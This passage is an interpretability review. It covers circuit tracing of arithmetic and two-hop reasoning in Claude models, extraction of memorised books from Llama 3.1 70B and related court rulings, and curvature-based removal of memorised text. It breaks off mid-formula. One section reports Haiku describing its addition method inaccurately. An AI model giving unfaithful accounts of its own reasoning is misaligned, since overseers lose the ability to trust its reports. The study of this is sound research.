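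One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and only 95 is close to 92. (A further path of intermediate precision helps with the estimate.)

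The last-digit path does contain a lookup table, since the model has memorised that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, much as schoolchildren do. But this one entry applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, and 55 entries cover every pair of digits.

A network like this can't easily skip the table. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be p(a) + q(b), with one contribution from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

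p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) = p(1) + q(3) + p(2) + q(4)

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem, and a later feature can respond to all the pairs that give the same last digit.

The interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now the one that 9 + 9 would give. If Haiku had stored 95 as the answer to the whole sum, there would have been no separate last digit to change. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the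 exact numbers. Suppressing the features for the approximate size left the last-digit path largely intact, as the graph predicted.

### Addition without a plus sign

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found it active in a table of astronomical observations that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One observation began at six minutes past the hour, and the feature was active where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45.

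The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. To test whether Haiku had memorised the citation, the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku was therefore using its addition table to date the article, although the text contained no instruction to add. The researchers do not know how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

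Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, but they also feed into later features that multiply 9 by 3. Features that respond to the form of the expression favour the multiplication.

### Haiku's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same estimates and last-digit features as before, so the description was wrong.

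The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating training texts that explain how people add, but it learned to add because training rewarded correct answers, whatever computation produced them. In this case, the explanation is closer to copying than the addition is. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method, even when the answer is right and the described method would also produce it.

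### Heuristics or a helix

Two other studies reached apparently different conclusions about addition in open models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, used a general algorithm or had memorised their answers. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" instead.

In experiments on Llama 3 8B, about 200 MLP units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do arithmetic correctly. Each addition or subtraction problem activates several units with narrow roles. For example, 226 − 68 activates a unit that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Other units respond to even numbers or to particular last digits. The model outputs the correct answer, 158, because many of these units make it more likely.

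The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to a type of rule. A unit matched a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covered, so many of the units follow their rules only loosely. Disabling all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong activated more of these units on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the units supported the right answer slightly less.

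Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia 6.9B saved during training. They found that the heuristics developed gradually, and saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This looks unlike grokking, but the earliest copy they examined was from step 23,000, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so it may have gone through a phase of memorisation before then.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. In each, they described the number a with nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The value a places the number on a line, and the other eight place it on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so they call the arrangement a helix.

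On the circle with T = 10, the number 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends halfway round the circle, where every number ending in 5 lies. The line and the circle with T = 100 give the approximate size of the sum.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and inserted the helix description of a number from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A description with nine powers of a, from a to a⁹, raised it by only 3.09. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

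Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add the angles with the same trigonometric identities as the "clock" in small networks, but they could not isolate this step, and later research disputes it in the small networks. There is stronger evidence for the helix, although the helix may be only one of several methods that these models use.

The two accounts overlap considerably. A unit that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activation is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with a formula made of such waves and straight lines, the model kept about 75% of the performance those units provide.

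Haiku's features support parts of both accounts. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules as Nikankin and colleagues, but the rules build on one another, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag. They also see the last-digit and size paths as high- and low-precision versions of the helix method. Some features don't fit that method, though, such as one for sums that start with 9, which would cover 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999.

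None of these accounts involves a table of complete sums. Whether the procedure is general depends partly on the range of numbers. An exact last digit and a good enough estimate always give the right answer, but there is no reason to expect the estimate to stay good enough however long the numbers are. Both studies of open models used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. A model that reads numbers digit by digit needs a further step to combine the digits.

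### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could skip the first step if it had stored a link between Dallas and Austin, two cities that often appear in the same texts.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these lead to features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

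To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed parts of it in Haiku. Without the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. Without the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

To change the state the model was representing, the researchers first ran it on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku now answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer. The model was looking up the capital of whatever state the intermediate features represented. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

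The experiment does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers had to suppress Texas and activate California strongly enough to override it. Such parallel routes were common in the graphs, which fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that many mechanisms run side by side.

### Facts that models know but fail to combine

Two-step questions are harder for language models than the Dallas example suggests. A model that can write out its reasoning can name Texas first and then use that word to find the capital. When it has to answer immediately, it often fails even if it can answer each step separately, which researchers call the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the linking fact, as Haiku retrieves Texas, but don't use it in later layers.

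A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name often appears near the country's. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The Dallas question would be a poor choice for such a test because Dallas and Austin probably appear together often, so the swap to California is better evidence of two-step reasoning than the correct answer.

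In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance, even though their training included combined questions and answers about 450 other couples.

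One possible reason is that the layers run in a fixed order. If a model stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into later ones, but the model still failed. They suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an answer, in a form it can't use to look up another fact.

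The same model did much better when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. It also got about 20% right when only one fact was invented and it already knew the other, such as who created a programming language. Since the invented people appeared in no earlier text, the model could not have memorised these answers. This shows that models can combine separately learned facts, and that a failure with invented facts may be due more to the experiment's design than to a limit of the model.

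A model's ability to answer two-step questions seems to depend heavily on its training data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled which people appeared in training texts that combined facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The models could then answer new two-step questions about those people but not about anyone else, even though they were 97% accurate on the single facts. They had therefore learned something more general than a list of memorised answers, but not a rule that worked for everyone in their training data.

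Recent models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Technetium is element 43, so the model has to find the winner for 1943. The table shows the share of questions that each of three models answered correctly without writing out any reasoning.

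| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku did very badly on the two-step questions, although it has a working two-step circuit for the Dallas question. Finding one such circuit is therefore weak evidence of how often a model can do the same thing on other questions.

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, and they raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Gemini's written reasoning can't be switched off in the usual way, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

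Even large models combine facts less reliably when they have to retrieve them from their weights than when the prompt supplies them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models on chains of real facts, using only chains whose separate facts each model knew. Without written reasoning, three large models answered two-fact chains correctly 37% to 64% of the time, and chains of four or more facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts instead, under invented names and mixed with 16 other chains, all three models answered two-fact chains correctly every time.

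### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they capture only a small part of what the model does. They show that Haiku has certain mechanisms, but not how often it uses them.

For some prompts, the imitation error hides all the steps that researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capital letters in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what led to the refusal.

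The method also takes the attention weights as given, without explaining why the model attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" later appears again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show the induction rule behind it. Similarly, when the researchers asked which year the Second World War ended and gave three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to features at option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

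Interventions make up for some of these weaknesses, but they are fairly coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, often in the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The effects in the two models were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over later layers. The main steps in the Dallas and addition examples are therefore more certain than the finer connections in their graphs.

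The labels can also be wrong. Looking only at examples of text, the researchers first thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for numbers ending in 5. They corrected the label by checking the feature against every two-digit sum, but no such complete check exists for a feature labelled "Texas". Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

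Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it, but they can now use the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of popular open models, with a website for exploring the graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper that describes the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library also lets researchers intervene on the features they find, so they can test a graph on the original model.

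## Harry Potter in the weights of Llama 3.1 70B

Nobody can work out the text of a novel the way they can work out 36 + 59, so a model that writes one out word for word must have stored it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

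The method detected little or no memorisation of most of the books in most of the models. The most striking exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it wrote out nearly the whole novel.

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 at random and the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

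### Measuring extraction

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it continues with the real text. But language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one attempt may fail where the next would succeed. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated how likely the model was to produce the passage. They took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and multiplied the probabilities of the other 50:

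p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the real 51st token, given the 50 tokens before it. The researchers can get all the factors from a single run by feeding in the real text and recording the model's prediction at each point.

Because there are 50 factors, small differences in each one have a huge effect on the result.

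| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

A model that gave each of the novelist's next words a probability of 0.5 would be guessing impressively well, but it would still need about a million billion attempts to produce the passage. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it, p, was at least 0.001, or one in a thousand attempts.

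They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in the second half of at least one extracted passage.

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was 96.3%. The next table shows coverage at higher thresholds for p, with two older models and a second novel, *Sandman Slim*, for comparison.

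| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

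Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. But its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, and the researchers could extract only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. Memorisation varied so much between books that this average is a poor guide to any one of them.

Researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others. Models are more likely to memorise popular books, probably because parts of those books appear in many other places. Training choices also matter. Every generation of Llama trained on Books3, but newer models had typically memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

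Coverage also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage from Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The figures are therefore lower bounds on how much of a book can be extracted. However, some passages from other books could not be extracted no matter how much of the preceding text the model received.

### The whole novel from six tokens

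High coverage does not mean that anyone could get a novel out of a model in practice, because the test takes its prompts from the real book and some passages would take hundreds of attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* in one go.

The researchers prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the book's first sentence, which is six tokens including the start-of-text marker. They used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations (here eight) and finally chooses the most probable. Beam search involves no randomness, so repeating the procedure should give the same result. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, with up to 3,000 tokens of its earlier output as the prompt for the next step.

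The model tended to signal the end of the text when it finished a chapter. The researchers helped in one way, by having their program replace this signal with the next chapter's number, such as "CHAPTER THREE". The number gives almost no information about what happens in the chapter.

The output was a near-exact copy of a 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a measure of how closely the word sequences matched, where 1 means identical. Most differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The prompt contained only earlier chapters, so induction heads could not have supplied the new ones. The text must have come from the weights, but the experiment does not show which parts of the network hold it.

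Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that is not representative of most books they tested. Researchers have also obtained long passages of copyrighted text from commercial models.

### Recalled text and guessed text

A model can reproduce text it never memorised if the text is easy to guess, such as a list of the numbers from one to fifty, or follows a template. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the copyright notice of a novel published after its training data ended, because these notices hardly vary from book to book.

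In other cases, a model has memorised a book's words from a different source. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the model could reproduce four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations that appear all over the internet, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

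Phi 4 was one of two checks on whether guesses could pass the researchers' test. For the other, the researchers ran the test with Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data ended. They tested about 62,000 passages from one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable passage had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, or about 0.48 per token. The threshold for extraction is about ten trillion times higher than that passage's probability.

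Prompts of up to 800 tokens did not change this result, which also rules out the explanation that longer prompts give the model more text to copy from. When 50 tokens of ordinary prose pass the test, the model is therefore very unlikely to have produced them by guessing.

A more direct way to separate recall from guessing is to train models with and without the text and compare them. *Counterfactual memorisation* is the difference between the two. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives a formal definition, which in simplified notation is

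mem(x) = E[L(x) | trained with x] − E[L(x) | trained without x]

Here x is the text, L(x) is a model's accuracy in predicting it, and E is the average over many training runs, each on a different random part of the data. Suppose models trained on page 40 of a guidebook predict 90% of its tokens correctly, misprints included, and models trained without it predict 40%. The page's score is then 0.5. The list of numbers would score close to zero, because both groups of models would predict nearly all of it correctly.

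*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced this measure and found memorisation in all three collections of text it examined. A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the experiments used 400 trained models. High-scoring texts were generally unusual, such as tables, lists, multilingual text and passages in capital letters. This makes sense, since general knowledge of English prose does little to help a model predict them.

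The models in those experiments were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3, and training a model like Llama 3.1 70B hundreds of times would be far too expensive. The checks by Cooper and colleagues are the practical substitute, but they are less exact than retraining the same model without *Harry Potter* because they compare a book the model trained on with different books it did not, or one model with another.

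The measure also understates memorisation of duplicated text. If a song's lyrics appear on a thousand websites, removing one copy from the training data has almost no effect, so that copy's score will be close to zero even if the model can recite the song. To measure how well a model had memorised *Harry Potter* with this measure, researchers would have to remove every copy of the novel and every long quotation from it.

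### How much the weights can hold

A model can memorise some books and still have far too little room for most of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorise by training models on random sequences, which can be predicted only by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, where one bit can store the answer to one yes-or-no question.

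For Llama 3.1 70B, this would give

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits ≈ 32 gigabytes

Meta reports training the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the weights would have room for one bit per 60 tokens. At about four characters per token, the text would take up about 60 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the estimated capacity. Even when compressed, it would far exceed that capacity.

The calculation extrapolates far beyond the models that Morris and colleagues trained, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights, about a forty-seventh as many as Llama 3.1 70B. Other estimates are also lower than 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in small transformers trained on random labels. At those rates, 70 billion weights would hold about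 18 or 7 gigabytes, which would make the gap wider.

So a model like this cannot work mainly by looking up its training texts word for word. It could still store a mixture of general rules, heuristics and separate facts. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples. They call this grokking, although the modular addition network grokked while it still had enough capacity to memorise all its training sums.

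Within this limit, the model could still store any particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 32 gigabytes could hold more than 100,000 uncompressed books of that length. A language model needs even less space for a novel, because it can partly predict each word from patterns it has learned from English text. Suppose these patterns give each token of *Harry Potter* an average probability of one in eight. Identifying the token then takes three more bits, since 2³ = 8. A novel of roughly 100,000 tokens would need 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the estimated capacity.

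### Courts and the definition of a copy

Information in the weights may or may not legally count as a copy. Cooper and colleagues observe that authors who sue AI companies in the United States tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, while the companies say the weights hold only statistical correlations. Neither description fits Llama 3.1 70B, which contains nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

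The researchers think Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of the books it has memorised, though US law might still permit it as fair use. They also consider class actions a poor way to settle claims about memorisation, because memorisation varies from book to book and model to model.

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I — 11 November 2025* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. The Munich regional court (LG München I) largely agreed.

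The court first had to decide whether the model contained the lyrics. It compared the originals with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Cooper and colleagues draw the same inference from long matches. The judges did not need to know which website the model had learned a song from, so the problem of duplicates did not arise.

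The Munich court LG München I held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that memorisation is a reproduction under German copyright law, because the work has a physical form in the model and people can perceive it indirectly by prompting the model. According to PwC, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the song lyrics only as probabilities. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that the law allows copying for text and data mining. As Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains, the court reasoned that keeping memorised text in the finished model serves no further mining.

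Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it essentially convincing, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. No single weight stands for a line of a song or a sentence of *Harry Potter*, but the weights together must specify the novel, because the six tokens that Cooper and colleagues typed cannot. Measuring a model's memory cannot answer Wyczik's objection, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, that the court stretched the word "reproduction" far beyond its intended meaning.

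On 31 July 2026, the same court ordered Suno, a company whose model generates songs from short descriptions, to stop reproducing five songs and the chorus of a sixth without GEMA's permission (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The songs included "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The court again found that the model had memorised the works and that this was reproduction. It separately found that Suno had infringed copyright by using the songs for training and by making the model and its outputs available.

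The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3. Both formats discard detail and need software to turn the stored numbers back into images or sound, yet people still regard an MP3 of a song as a copy. The comparison is less apt in another respect, because the numbers in an MP3 file encode one recording, while a model uses the same weights for everything it produces, including songs that resemble none of its training data.

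An English ruling seems to contradict those from Munich. The High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), issued a week before the OpenAI judgment, concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training by the end of the trial, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because she found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*).

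The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between this judgment and the Suno ruling, but the courts had very different cases before them. GEMA set out to prove that the models contained the works, and it had outputs that matched them. Getty, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out, never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. The judge therefore did not reject evidence like GEMA's, and her ruling leaves open what an English court would decide if a claimant proved that a model had memorised its work. (Researchers have extracted some training pictures from image generators.)

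The difference in evidence explains much of the split, but the legal arguments differed too. GEMA's claim about the weights depended on what the models contained. Getty instead argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because creating its weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. On that reading, a model could be an infringing copy of a picture it had not memorised, which goes further than either Munich ruling.

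Both the OpenAI and the Getty judgments have gone to appeal. OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Union's Court of Justice may influence the outcome. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case before that court, which was expected to clarify how to interpret the relevant EU law.

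Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported a Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Neither appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. A key question in the Getty appeal is whether a model must store a work to be an infringing copy of it. If the judges decide it does not, English courts could find that a model infringes copyright without determining what its weights contain.

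## Removing recitation or reasoning from a language model

Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of *Harry Potter*. To find out where in the weights such a text is stored, and whether the same weights also help the model to reason, researchers can disable part of a model and see which abilities it loses. In October 2025, researchers removed the parts of a model's weights that matter least on average. The model stopped reciting most of the texts it had memorised but could still solve logic problems. In July 2026, another team suppressed a small part of a model's activations. That model still wrote fluently but failed at questions with an unspoken intermediate step.

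The two teams used different models, disabled different things and tested different abilities, so we can't conclude from their results that language models have separate mechanisms for copying and for reasoning.

### Why shared directions bend the loss

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, edited OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data is public. Their method depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

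A direction in weight space is a recipe for changing many weights together. In a trained model, a small step of size ε along a direction raises the loss by roughly

½ × c × ε²

where c is the curvature in that direction. If c is large, the loss bends upwards sharply. If c is close to zero, the loss stays flat and the step does little harm.

Earlier studies looked at one training example at a time and found high curvature around memorised ones. A model needs precise weights to reproduce an exact text, so a small change can introduce errors. But directions used only for memorised texts have low curvature when averaged over many examples. Suppose that 1,000 texts all rely on one direction, each with a curvature of 2, so the average is also 2. Another direction matters only for one of these texts, a memorised poem, with a curvature of 100. Its average is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, so it looks almost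 flat, even though changing the weights along it would stop the model from reproducing the poem.

Nobody can calculate the curvature for every combination of 7 billion weights, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the vectors a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to a change there. They then calculated two averages:

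A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

The main directions of A are the vectors vⱼ, with sizes μⱼ, and those of G are the vectors uᵢ, with sizes λᵢ. Together they split the matrix into simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each piece reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction, with strength Cᵢⱼ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢ × μⱼ, which is large if inputs often point along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ.

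The researchers collected these averages from about 20 million tokens of text. In layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32, they ranked the pieces of two MLP matrices by curvature, kept the highest-ranked pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

### What the curvature edit removed

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected passages that the original model, given 64 tokens, could continue word for word for another 48. They also used famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on these and other tests, and includes BalancedSubnet, an earlier method for removing memorised text, for comparison.

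| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Evaluating "true or false" expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
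| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the original model continued with the real sentence, while the edited model added that Privet Drive was in London. The edited model could still recite the start of the US Constitution. It was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. This is about the same as choosing among 23 equally likely tokens instead of 19.

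An image classifier provided a cleaner test. The researchers had given random labels to 10% of its training pictures, so they knew exactly what it had to memorise. After a similar edit, the share of these pictures to which the classifier gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned general rules that also applied to the mislabelled pictures, but the memorised labels had been overriding them.

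The damage to arithmetic in OLMo is harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had memorised sums or had been using specialised directions to calculate precisely. Claude 3.5 Haiku's table of digit pairs shows how both could be true. The entry for 6 and 9 helps with many sums but is irrelevant to most text, so its average curvature might be low.

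The edit had a similar effect on recall of facts. The edited model recalled common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. (The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, since it came from an earlier OLMo model.) The edit therefore separates widely used parts of the network from narrowly used ones. The narrowly used parts contain much of what a model has memorised, but they may also contain some of its general procedures.

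Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised texts, which might return after further training. In a stress test with altered prompts, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The method also relies on some examples of memorised text, which the researchers used to choose which layers to edit.

### The Jacobian lens

The other experiment started with the activations and looked for concepts that a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

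For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

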